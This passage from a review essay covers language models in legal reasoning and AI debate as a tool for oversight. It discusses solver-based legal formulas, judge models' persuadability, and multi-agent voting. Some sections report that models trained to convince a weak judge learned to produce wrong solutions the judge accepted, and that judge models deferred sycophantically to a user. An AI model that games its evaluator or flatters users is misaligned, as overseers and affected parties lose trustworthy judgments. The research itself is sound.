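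The final sentence is two years in prison and a fine of 10,000 yuan. The solver set only the three-year limit, and the judge model chose the two years. In the L4M version of the case, Chen and colleagues put the correct sentence at around one year. They report that a model working from a prompt alone overestimated it at two years, and that L4M moved the recommendation towards one year. The two versions are only loosely comparable, because the L4M one involves an accomplice and a different drug, MDMA.

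The L4M version also has a discrepancy, since the synopsis gives the weight of the drugs as 10 grams but both agents report 6. This made no difference, because both weights are below the relevant threshold of 20 grams.

### Facts that the case does not give

When real case files lack information, LexGuard's prompt for the detailed fields instructs the model to pick "the most reasonable default", and to choose leniently for fields that affect severity. The lenient default solves the problem of the unknown price, since the model would enter a low value and the upper theft clause would fail. It also gives the accused the benefit of the doubt.

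However, it creates an incentive to be vague. A defendant's account that omits the weight of the drugs would tend to receive the most lenient clause. A search for slanted language would not find this kind of manipulation, because leaving out a fact requires no loaded words.

Other defaults work against the defendant. In the trafficking rules, the default age is 18 or over. The system applied this default to a man born in 1974 without using the birth date it was given. The result was correct, but the same error would treat a 17-year-old as an adult. The prompt also required some value for each field. The record for the recidivism statute states that the defendant completed parole within the last five years, although nothing in the text suggests that he was ever on parole.

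A system could instead mark the field as unknown. In the L4M paper, recidivism is supposed to stay in the case only if admissible evidence supports both the earlier criminal sentence and the five-year window. Otherwise it becomes unknown, and the system goes back to revise instead of producing a verdict. If LexGuard had applied that standard strictly to the printed drug case, it should have stopped when it checked the evidence for the earlier sentence.

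*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar choice for tax law. A model translates statutes and facts into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, and a solver computes the answer. The paper reports abstentions separately from wrong answers. Users can then send undecided cases to a person, whereas a default answer would make those cases look like ordinary decisions. But a party who benefits from delay could make a case vague on purpose.

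### Errors in the formulas

A mistake in a statute's formula is in one way worse than a misread fact, because it affects every case tested against that rule. For LexGuard, Chen and colleagues first check that each rule is well formed, then look for rules that are contradictory, empty or too broad, and finally test whether known cases trigger the expected statutes and clauses. For L4M, they also repaired formulas when the solver's results differed widely from court decisions.

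Known cases can only reveal errors that affect them. If a model translates "under 10,000 euros" as $v \le 10{,}000$, the tests will miss the error unless they include a case involving exactly 10,000 euros. Rare offences may have hardly any test cases. If courts have been applying a statute badly, repairing the formula to fit their past decisions will move it towards their practice and away from the text.

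A solver can find some of these errors without any cases. A search for a value that meets the thresholds of both theft clauses would return $v = 10{,}000$ and expose the faulty boundary. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes this kind of check for a language that extends Catala, a programming language for law, with obligations and time. It treats a model's translation of a statute as random, so the same text may yield different programs. To prove that a required property always holds, the system negates the property and uses the solver Z3 to search for an input that satisfies the negation. If no such input exists, the property holds for every possible case. This works only for properties that someone has stated. If the model had put both theft thresholds at 100,000 euros, a check of whether the two clauses fit together would miss the error, because they would still be consistent with each other.

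LexGuard's own general template contains a subtler error. One part of the clause guard requires that some result in the case be serious enough, and another requires that some act by the suspect have caused some result. As printed, the template doesn't require these to be the same result. Suppose a man bruises someone's arm in a brawl, and the victim later breaks a leg in an unrelated fall. If both injuries are in the record, the broken leg meets the severity condition and the bruise meets the causation condition, so the man falls under the clause for serious injury. The worked example for minor harm in the same appendix links the two conditions correctly, so the actual formulas may be sound. Still, the mistake is easy to overlook, and neither a syntax check nor most test cases would catch it.

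### Vague standards

Some legal conditions are precise enough for a solver. A Chinese judicial interpretation from 2016, for example, treats 20 to 100 grams of MDMA as a relatively large quantity, and L4M turns this into a numerical rule. Many conditions are vaguer. LexGuard's template grades harm as minor, serious or especially serious, and a language model has to decide which grade fits. The solver can work out what follows from "serious", but the legal argument is usually about whether the harm was serious.

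The categories can also leave out a distinction that matters. The template has four mental states: intentional, negligent, knowing and unknown. Taking the watch is theft if Roth means to keep it, but not if he means to return it within the hour as a prank, and the template would label both intentional. A statute's formula could record the difference in another field, if whoever wrote it saw the need.

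Chen and colleagues acknowledge much of this, including that errors in identifying people or conditions can spread through the whole process, that their system covers statutes but not case law or open-ended standards, and that it cannot fully represent provisions that legislators deliberately left ambiguous. They argue in the L4M paper that a formula is a controlled simplification and is not meant to capture the whole meaning of the law. Judges will always have discretion, and a good system should make their interpretive choices visible so that others can check them.

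This is a fair defence of the formulas, since a lawyer can read the rule for fraud and object to it, but it is less convincing for the fields. An entry that reads "Condition: serious" shows the choice but gives no reason for it, so anyone contesting it has to go back to the narrative. Cao, Ho and colleagues (2026) start from this concern in *Neuro-Symbolic Adaptive Collaboration of Arena-Based Argumentative LLMs for Contestable Legal Reasoning*. They object that language models' usual explanations give users no formal way to verify a decision or intervene in it, and they propose a system that combines arguing models with formal logic to provide one.

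### Having people write the rules

Lawyers could write the formulas and use a model only to read the case. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Legal Expertise and LLMs*, did this for one Chinese offence, causing a serious traffic accident. Legal experts reduced the law to 19 elements, such as how many people died, whether the driver fled and whether the driver had been drinking, and used logical operators to link them to three sentencing ranges. A language model identifies which elements are present in the case, and the experts' rules then determine the range.

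The researchers compared this with asking the model directly, with and without the legal text, on 3,000 court judgments. These are the shares of cases in which three of the ten models reached the right range:

| Model | Asked directly | Given the legal text | Experts' rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.4% | 38.2% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.2% | 81.4% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.0% | 92.1% | 92.2% |

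The rules greatly improved the scores of weak models but barely helped DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length. The scores are less impressive than they look, because 2,468 of the 3,000 sentences were in the lowest range. A program that always chose that range would score 82.3%, better than GPT-4o-mini with the experts' rules. Seven of the ten models scored between 91% and 92.3% with the rules, which suggests that their remaining errors share a cause, perhaps facts missing from the judgments or courts that departed from the rules.

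For a model that already applies the law well, then, the main benefit of a formula may be that people can inspect it. The design could also make manipulative framing harder, though Shen and colleagues did not test this. Most of their elements are plain facts, and the number of deaths is harder to slant than whether Keller gave up control because of a lie. But traffic accidents suit this approach unusually well, and the experts' work covers only one offence. The researchers suggest generating the rules automatically in future, which would bring back the translation errors that the experts avoided.

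In intermediate designs, people constrain how the rules are written, but a model still has to turn each new story into facts. *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (Kant, Nabi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on whether a contract covered a particular claim. The models either answered directly, encoded the contract and the claim as logic without help, or followed a framework for encoding the contract. The researchers found the guided version promising. The tax study tested models with and without correct encodings of the statutes and worked examples of how to apply them.

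## How a model judge responds to two competing advocates

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose answers they could not check themselves. A person who can't find a flaw alone may recognise it once an opponent points it out.

### Why debate might favour the truth

In the debate game, two agents see a question and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge picks the agent who said the most useful true things. One agent's win is the other's loss. The scheme depends on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie.

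A little logic shows what an opponent adds. Let $H$ be the judge, who answers 1 for yes and 0 for no. A lone advocate can win the judge over to a claim $q$ if there is some argument $x$ that the judge accepts:

$$\exists x \; H(q, x) = 1$$

An advocate who faces an opponent needs an argument that survives every possible reply $y$:

$$\exists x \, \forall y \; H(q, x, y) = 1$$

In the watch case, the argument that Roth lied and Keller handed him the watch might persuade a judge of fraud if nobody answers it. The argument fails once an opponent replies that Keller kept her eyes on him and so never gave up control of the watch.

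Irving and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds of debate, a judge who can only make quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in many board games. The proof assumes that the agents never miss an argument and that the judge assesses the last step correctly. Irving and colleagues treat the result as an analogy and leave it to experiments to show whether debate works with real judges.

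Legal argument also differs from their game, in which agents choose what to argue and may even agree, so no agent has to lie. Advocate agents have to argue for their assigned sides, so in a case with a clear answer, one of them has to argue for the wrong side. An agent in their game can win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments. This suits statutes well, since a charge fails if any one element is missing, but it suits vague standards less well, because a judge who has to weigh many small considerations may not learn much from a dispute over one of them.

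Irving and colleagues worried that judges might keep a false belief whatever the opposing advocate argued. Manipulative framing could cause this, because a slanted narrative can give the judge a false belief before either advocate speaks.

Truth may also have less of an advantage than the theory requires. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models argued for true and false claims in conversation with people. True and false claims were equally persuasive to people who had little confidence in their first answer. False claims did relatively worse only with people who were already confident of the truth. Truth had a smaller advantage when the persuader was a model than when it was a human. These persuaders had no opponent, though, so the study measured how easily people are misled without testing how easily an opponent could refute a false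 claim.

### The first tests with language models

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer, right half the time and wrong half the time, while the judge asks questions. The judges chose correctly between two answers at these rates:

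| Judge | No help | One consultant | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The judge became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. The theory predicts this, because skill at arguing does less harm when someone equally skilled can reply.

But the debaters could quote from a story that the judge couldn't read, and much of the benefit may have come from those quotations. Model judges that could read the story themselves were right 92.5% of the time. In most legal systems that use AI advocates, the judge model reads the case narrative along with the arguments, so the advocates have less to add.

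In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate and consultancy on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions on which the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but it brought little or no benefit over letting the judge answer alone when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline. A judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

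They also let the model choose which answer to defend. Judges found a lone consultant equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. With an opponent present, judges rejected wrong choices much more often and accepted right ones slightly less often.

### When a critic helps

Researchers have more recently tested when debate works. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave a strong model programming problems and logic puzzles to solve. A critic then agreed or disagreed with its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100. In the other two, it made no difference.

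The critic helped when it was better than the unaided judge at recognising wrong solutions, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B, one of the judges that did not benefit, worked through the problem itself in at least 67% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in at most 31%. It had started summarising the dispute instead of examining the solution. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and rebuttals made almost no difference.

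Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. If the rule does hold, an advocate has no obvious advantage over the judge in spotting errors when a legal system uses one model for every role. Siedler used the same model for the prosecution, the defence and the judge in each experiment. An advocate in such a system may still help by looking for facts the judge would not have looked for, but unlike the critics in Elasky and colleagues' tests, it is not free to agree with a correct solution.

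An opponent can also help in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model learned to solve mathematics problems by trying to convince a weaker judge. Without a critic, the model increasingly learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and slightly raised the model's best accuracy, from 73% to about 75%.

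This worked only when the critic had to be brief. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers think training will usually teach debaters to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. The same is likely for AI legal advocates trained to win.

### Judges who start with a false belief

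Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested the worry about false beliefs directly in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued, one for a true statement on the topic and the other for a false one.

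People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debates and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a session with one consultant. The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks, because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. Switching to random guesses would have raised their accuracy by almost nine points.

Judge models without planted beliefs started from a much higher level, and debate affected them in different ways:

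| Judge model | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant.

The researchers also planted beliefs in some of the models through the instructions they gave them. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before the debates and 8.1% afterwards, whereas a lone consultant raised its accuracy from 11% to 21%. Two balanced advocates seem to have given this model material to support the false belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved after debate, but only from 3.5% to 20.2%.

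An instruction to hold a belief is far stronger than a slanted paragraph in a case file, so these figures exaggerate the danger for law. But they show that an opposing argument can leave a planted belief in place, or even strengthen it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs, so slanted wording may also affect the advocates. If it leads the underlying model to believe that Roth committed fraud, the agent assigned to argue against fraud may do a worse job.

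### Measuring persuadability in split appeals

The experiments described so far used questions with right answers. Suttle and Lillis instead studied legal questions on which competent judges had disagreed. They took 15 appeals with at least one dissenting judge, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, and had a language model summarise the facts and the main arguments of each.

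GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, 1,200 arguments in all. Their instructions required them to be honest and faithful to the scenario, so the experiment concerns differences in skill more than deception. In each trial, a judge model read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each party, written by different advocates, and then chose the winner. There were about 24,000 trials and 20 judge set-ups, some of which used the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

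Because each advocate appeared at random on either side of each case, the merits should have favoured none of them. A judge unaffected by the quality of the advocacy would let each advocate win about half the time. Pairwise persuadability measures the departure from that:

$$p_2 = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the numbers of trials each advocate won against the other, and $n$ is the number of trials between them. Suppose two advocates meet 100 times and one wins 73. Then

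$$p_2 = \frac{|73 - 27|}{200} = 0.23$$

which is 23 points above an even split. The measure runs from 0 to 0.5, where 0.5 means that the same advocate always wins. Population persuadability applies the same idea to all six pairs of advocates, by adding up the differences and dividing by twice the total number of trials.

Every judge was persuadable to some extent. The stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of the time across all pairs, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. A party before the most persuadable judge, DeepSeek-chat, would therefore benefit greatly from having the better advocate.

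Low scores need careful interpretation because the formula ignores which advocate is ahead, so luck always pushes the score up. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge who tossed a coin would produce an average gap of about eight wins, and so a score of about 0.04 instead of 0. The lowest population score in the study was 0.08. Suttle and Lillis's significance tests indicate that luck alone does not explain the scores, but the difference between the least persuadable judge and a coin toss is smaller than the scale suggests.

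More reasoning had little effect on how easily the models were persuaded. Persuadability fell in five of six comparisons among the large closed models and rose in some smaller models, but almost none of these differences were statistically significant.

### The order of the arguments

Suttle and Lillis reran the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the order of the parties and their arguments reversed. This changed the winner in 11% of trials for the most consistent judges and 58% for the least consistent, GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning.

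Of the 20 set-ups, three consistently favoured the party that came first and five the party that came second. Those five resemble the student judges in Thibaut and Walker's research, who gave more weight to whoever spoke last. Mistral Small had the strongest preference, choosing the first party in only 35% of trials. Other judges changed many answers without favouring either position. GPT-5-nano chose the first party about half the time, yet most of its results changed, which is roughly what tossing a coin would produce.

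Some of these changes would have happened anyway, since models can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Suttle and Lillis measured how often each judge gave its most common answer when it read no arguments, and concluded that order usually mattered much more than ordinary variation. However, that figure is not directly comparable to the rate at which answers changed. If a judge gives its usual answer 89% of the time, two runs of the same prompt will disagree anywhere from 11% of the time, if the variation is concentrated in a few cases, to 20%, if it is spread evenly over all of them.

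| Judge set-up | Usual answer without arguments | Expected disagreement between two runs | Results changed by reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 97% | 3–6% | 18% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 94% | 6–11% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, smaller thinking budget | 89% | 11–20% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 89% | 11–20% | 14% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 72% | 28–40% | 58% |

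By this estimate, the order of the arguments clearly affected Sonnet and Qwen3-32B, but ordinary variation could explain all the changes in five of the 20 set-ups, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1 with low reasoning. The estimate is rough because the arguments themselves may make a judge more or less consistent. Rerunning the identical prompt with both arguments would be a better control.

Reversing the order is also an easy safeguard. Khan and colleagues had their model judges assess each debate twice, once in each order. A legal system could do the same and send a case to a person whenever the two verdicts differ. With the most consistent judges, about one case in nine would go to a person if the cases were as hard as the debates in the study.

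### Two explanations for a low score

A low persuadability score can mean either that a judge keeps to its own view of the case or that it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one. Suppose two advocates take turns arguing for theft and fraud in the watch case. A competent judge chooses theft every time, so each advocate wins when arguing for theft, which is half the time. A judge who tosses a coin also lets each advocate win half the time, so both judges score close to zero.

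To separate the two explanations, Suttle and Lillis ran one-sided trials. They first had each judge decide the case without any arguments, then showed it an argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite result. In one version, the judge saw only the facts, the legal question and this argument. In the other, it also saw its own earlier answer, and the argument came as a reply from the user. The results for six of the set-ups show how differently judges with similar two-sided scores can behave:

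| Judge set-up | Population persuadability, two-sided | Changed answer, opposing argument only | Changed answer, earlier answer included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, larger thinking budget | 0.11 | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.11 | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 0.10 | 11% | 55% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 82% | 77% |
| Magistral Small | 0.11 | 86% | 92% |
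| DeepSeek-chat | 0.19 | 76% | 59% |

(The one-sided figures for Gemini come from version 3.1, because Google had withdrawn the earlier one.)

Gemini 3 Pro and Magistral Small have the same two-sided score, but a single argument changed Gemini's answer in fewer than one trial in ten and Magistral's in almost nine out of ten. Gemini's low score probably reflects its own view of the case. Almost any argument seems to sway Magistral, so two opposing arguments largely cancel out and an irrelevant factor can decide the case. In the main experiment, when the advocates had seen only the facts, Magistral clearly favored one party in eight of the 15 cases, each time the party listed second.

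A court that chose a judge model by its persuadability score alone could therefore pick one of the worst. It would also need, at least, to test each model with only one advocate and with the two advocates in reverse order.

### Deference to the user

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger thinking budget changed its answer in 11% of trials when it saw only the opposing argument, but in 55% when it also saw its own earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis had expected a judge reminded of its answer to be more inclined to keep it. The GPT models and the large open models behaved that way, but all four Claude set-ups became 31 to 59 percentage points more likely to change their answer.

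Both versions contained the same argument, but in this one the model had already taken a position and a user was disagreeing with it. Suttle and Lillis attribute the result to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which models can acquire when developers train them to be helpful. They think a two-sided hearing largely removes the problem because it gives the judge no single user position to agree with. The prompt attributes the arguments to "one side" and "the other side", and the user asks only for a decision.

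This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. Compared with the 55% condition, the two-sided trials added an opposing argument and also left out the judge's earlier answer. Leaving out that answer was enough to bring Sonnet down to 11% even with only one advocate. Measuring the second advocate's effect would require showing the judge its earlier answer along with both arguments. Until then, the safest advice is to have the judge decide in a fresh conversation, with no record of an earlier verdict and no hint of what the user wants.

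Subtracting the two-sided figure from the one-sided figure does not show how much protection a second advocate provides, because the two figures measure different things. The one-sided figure is the share of trials in which the judge departs from its own first answer. The two-sided figure is a measure of how unevenly wins are divided between the advocates, regardless of the judge's first answer. For Sonnet, whose one-sided figure was 55% and whose highest pairwise score in the main trials was 0.25, the 30-point difference is therefore meaningless.

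Persuadability can be zero even when arguments change many of the judge's decisions. If two equally skilled advocates each argued against the judge's first answer half the time, and their arguments made the judge abandon it in 40% of trials, each advocate would still win half the time. Unlike the main trials, the one-sided trials also used only GPT-5.1's arguments, which always opposed the judge's first answer.

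For a valid comparison, researchers would record the judge's first answer, then count how often it changes after one opposing argument alone and after the same argument with a reply. Suttle and Lillis have published their data, so others could make at least a rough comparison.

### Legal content or good writing?

A better advocate might win by raising a point the judge would otherwise have missed, which should improve the decision, or by making the same points more elegantly, which should not matter. Suttle and Lillis looked for signs of both.

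Half of the arguments came from advocates who had seen only the facts and the legal question, and half from advocates who had also read a summary of the arguments made in the real case. If judges are persuaded by content, the summaries should help weak advocates most and narrow the gap between advocates. The gap narrowed for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a statistically significant amount.

Suttle and Lillis then had GPT-4o argue against itself, with hints on one side only, and did the same with GPT-5.1. The side with hints won more often for both models and with all four judges, between 51% and 68% of the time. GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, gained more from the hints, which suggests that content matters. Suttle and Lillis calculate that the side with hints would come out ahead in all eight comparisons by chance only about once in 256 tries. This overstates the evidence if the judges read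 the same arguments, because the eight results would not be independent.

The third test compared countries. Models probably know American law better than Irish law, so if they respond to legal content, they should be better at telling good arguments from bad ones in American cases. Persuadability was higher for the American cases than for the Irish ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. But with only five cases per country, the American appeals may just have been more open to argument. Before reporting the results, Suttle and Lillis also explain why persuadability might be higher in the Irish cases, since a judge that knows little about the law has less to rely on besides the advocates. The result therefore only weakly supports the view that content matters.

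Together, these tests suggest that content has some influence, but they don't show how much of GPT-5.1's large lead over GPT-4o came from better legal points.

### How human readers rated the advocates

Two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments and chose the one in each pair more likely to persuade a judge. Both arguments in a pair were for the same side of the same case. The graduates agreed on 100 pairs, slightly more than the 90 expected by chance.

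Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the judge models did. But the judge models consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while one graduate placed Gemini 3 Pro last and the other Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judge models therefore seem to respond to something in the arguments that these readers did not value. However, two graduates who rarely agreed are a poor standard, and the study did not include experienced judges or lawyers.

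A larger study found closer agreement between models and people outside law. In *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025), 23 models rated 631 debate speeches, each of which 15 people had already rated. The larger models ranked the speeches in roughly the same order as people did but gave lower scores, especially to machine-written speeches from older systems.

When Sternlicht and colleagues added new speeches by GPT-4.1, all five judge models in this comparison rated them above speeches by expert human debaters. No people rated the new speeches, so it is unclear whether they were better or only closer to what models rate highly. In a court that lets a model assess written submissions, a party whose lawyer writes without AI could be at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to the case.

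### The number and kind of arguments

Suttle and Lillis also tested whether judges simply favor the side that makes more arguments. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 count the separate arguments in each submission. Two research assistants who tried counting them agreed on only one of 50 submissions, so such counts are partly subjective.

For most judges, the number of arguments made little difference. The four Qwen set-ups and GPT-5-nano with medium reasoning favoured the advocate with more arguments, who won 54% to 59% of trials before these judges. Both Gemini 3 Pro set-ups and GPT-5.1 with low reasoning favoured the advocate with fewer, who won 55% to 57%. Making more arguments would therefore help before some judges and hurt before others. The number of arguments does not explain why GPT-5.1 beat GPT-4o as an advocate, since both averaged between 3.7 and 3.8.

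The kind of argument mattered more. The researchers sorted arguments into four types:

- **Text:** what the words of the law say. In the watch case, the fraud statute requires the owner to give up control because of the lie.
- **Purpose:** what the law is for. Fraud statutes exist to punish people who lie to get property.
- **System:** how a reading fits with the rest of the law. Treating the case as fraud would blur the line between fraud and theft.
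- **Precedent:** what courts have decided before.

Submissions that relied mainly on the statute's text did best, and those that relied mainly on its purpose did worst. Mixing several types of argument had little effect. GPT-5.1 made purpose its main argument in about 36% of its submissions, compared with 55% to 66% for the other advocates, which may partly explain why it won so often.

Suttle and Lillis point out that advocates may argue from purpose when the text is against them, in which case their weak position explains both the choice of argument and the loss. The results therefore do not show that arguments from purpose always fail. The labels for each submission's main argument are also rough, since Sonnet matched the researchers' label in only half of the 50 test submissions. If the preference for text is real, it should help against emotional framing such as Mrs Keller's tears, which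 have no bearing on what a statute says, but it might make judges more vulnerable to a misquoted statute.

### What hard cases cannot show about accuracy

Suttle and Lillis chose split appeals because advocacy matters most when the law allows more than one answer. But without an agreed right answer, their results cannot show whether advocates make judges more accurate. GPT-5.1 wins nine times out of ten when DeepSeek-chat is the judge, which may be because its legal reasoning is better or because its prose is more persuasive. The outcome of the real appeal is not a reliable check on the model's decisions, since at least one competent judge thought that outcome was wrong.

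The results also do not show how easily an advocate could lead a judge to a wrong answer in a clear case. Suttle and Lillis assume that a competent judge would answer an easy question correctly whatever the advocates wrote, but they did not test this. They also had no human comparison for the appeals. Senior judges may be just as easily swayed by a good barrister, in which case a 73% win rate for the better advocate would be normal for a court.

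Cases with a known answer would allow a more direct test. Researchers could have GPT-5.1 argue for fraud and GPT-4o argue for theft in the original watch case, then swap them and compare the verdicts. If the judge chose theft both times, its openness to persuasion in the split appeals would be much less worrying. If it chose fraud whenever GPT-5.1 argued for it, the better advocate would be winning with the legally wrong answer.

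## Debate rounds, voting and accuracy on legal questions

Exam questions, unlike split appeals, have agreed right answers. Researchers have used them to test how accurate agents are when they argue assigned sides, and when they all answer the same question, read each other's answers and are free to agree.

### Assigned sides and free deliberation

Steging and colleagues tried both arrangements with GPT-5-mini. In their courtroom version, a plaintiff agent argues that the answer is yes, a defendant agent argues that it is no, the plaintiff replies, and a judge model decides. This takes four model calls. In the free version, three agents answer, revise twice after reading each other's responses, and then vote, which takes nine calls. In another version, one agent defends its answer against four critics, all played by a single model. This takes about 3.5 calls on average. The baseline uses one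 call.

The questions came from law school exams, the Japanese bar exam, US tax cases, privacy policies and a non-legal logic test, with 250 from each. The researchers scored the answers by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall $R$ (the share of true "yes" cases that the system finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Average F1 differed by no more than 1.5 points across the four methods. Free deliberation did best on three datasets and the courtroom version on two.

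The methods still gave different answers. Each multi-agent version disagreed with the single model on about 7.5% to 10% of questions. When there are only two possible answers, exactly one side of each disagreement is right. If the methods disagree on a share $d$ of questions, and the multi-agent version is right in a share $c$ of those, its accuracy differs from the single model's by

$$d\,(2c-1)$$

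The courtroom version was right in 47.0% of its disagreements, which lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points at a 10% disagreement rate. Free deliberation was right in 51.9%, raising accuracy by at most 0.4 points, and the version with critics was right in 42.6%, lowering it by up to 1.5 points. Each version had only about 94 to 125 disagreements, too few to show that any of these percentages differs from 50%.

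Some of the disagreements are probably random, but Steging and colleagues don't report how often the single model's answers changed when it was rerun. They found a significant difference with McNemar's test, which detects whether more answers switched in one direction than the other, such as from "no" to "yes". The test doesn't show that there were more switches than reruns would have produced.

However, wrong "no" answers made up a smaller share of the courtroom version's errors (66%) than of the single model's (82%). Steging and colleagues suggest that the polarised roles may explain this. But the plaintiff, who always argues for "yes", also speaks first and last, and the extra turn could have the same effect. Letting the side that argues for "no" speak first and last instead would distinguish between the two explanations.

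One privacy question shows how a vote can be right for a bad reason. The policy covered any information indicating a device's position, and the models had to say whether this included WiFi location. The single model said no because the policy never mentions WiFi. In the courtroom version, the plaintiff pointed to the broad definition and the judge agreed. The free agents also voted yes, by two to one, but one of the two justified its vote by referring to the collection of phone numbers, which the clause does not mention. Voting gives that answer the same weight as a well-argued one, though a judge who reads the explanations can dismiss it.

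### Consensus and voting

*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) compared two ways of turning several views into one decision, using 264 Japanese bar questions. Each question gives one or more articles of the Civil Code and asks whether a statement follows from them. Three agents had different expert personas but the same neutral instructions. None was assigned a side, so the results concern free deliberation rather than advocacy.

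Under the consensus rule, the agents talk until all of them agree, or until they reach a turn limit, when a two-thirds majority is enough. Under the voting rule, they talk for a fixed number of rounds and then each ranks the possible answers. The average accuracy over three years of questions was:

| Model | Single answer | Vote of three samples, no debate | Debate to consensus | Debate, then vote |
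|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9% | 80.7% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2% | 90.0% | 88.6% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.6% | 83.0% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9% | 73.1% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that debate helps capable models with room to improve, makes little difference to the best ones and harms weak ones. The evidence for harm to weak models comes from Llama alone. Capability also can't explain why the small Qwen3-8B overtook Qwen3-32B when both debated and then voted.

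The gains for two of the Qwen models are large, but the comparison without debate was weak. It used only three samples at a temperature of 0.1, which are likely to be nearly identical, so voting among them probably can't correct many errors. Some of the gain may therefore come from the variety the personas added or from the extra model calls.

In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, adding agents improved accuracy modestly, while adding rounds lowered it. One question asked whether a creditor who holds land as security pays the land's management costs unless the contract provides otherwise. All three agents correctly answered yes at first, but switched to no in the second round after one objected that the article contains no such exception. An advocate assigned to argue for "yes" would at least have had to answer the objection.

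Debate also contributed less to the successes than it seems to have. A single model missed an exception in Article 102 in all three of its runs. In the debate, the first agent noticed the exception and the other two agreed. On Article 136, the first agent misread an exception and the other two again agreed, so the first agent's reading decided the outcome in both transcripts.

Disagreement can still be a useful warning. For mid-range models, unanimous votes were right about 70% of the time. Split votes, about a quarter of the total, were right only 48% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues suggest sending split votes to a person. Out of 100 questions, that would catch about 13 errors but miss about 22 where the vote was unanimous. *Jagged Judges* similarly reports that agreement within a panel of models was the best inexpensive predictor of which verdicts would hold under pressure. Advocates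 with assigned sides can't provide this warning, because they disagree about every case.

### Argument graphs

A system can also weigh arguments instead of counting agents. Cao, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Collaboration of Arena-Based Argumentative LLMs for Explainable and Contestable Legal Reasoning*, have some agents support a claim and others attack it. A model scores each argument between 0.1 and 1, and the arguments become points in a graph, with links for support and attack. The decision then takes four steps:

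1. When two opposing arguments have scores less than 0.2 apart, a model picks the stronger one. An argument that wins a share $w$ of these clashes has its score changed by $0.15(2w-1)$.
2. The program adds up the strengths of the supporting arguments and subtracts those of the attacking ones, which gives $E$.
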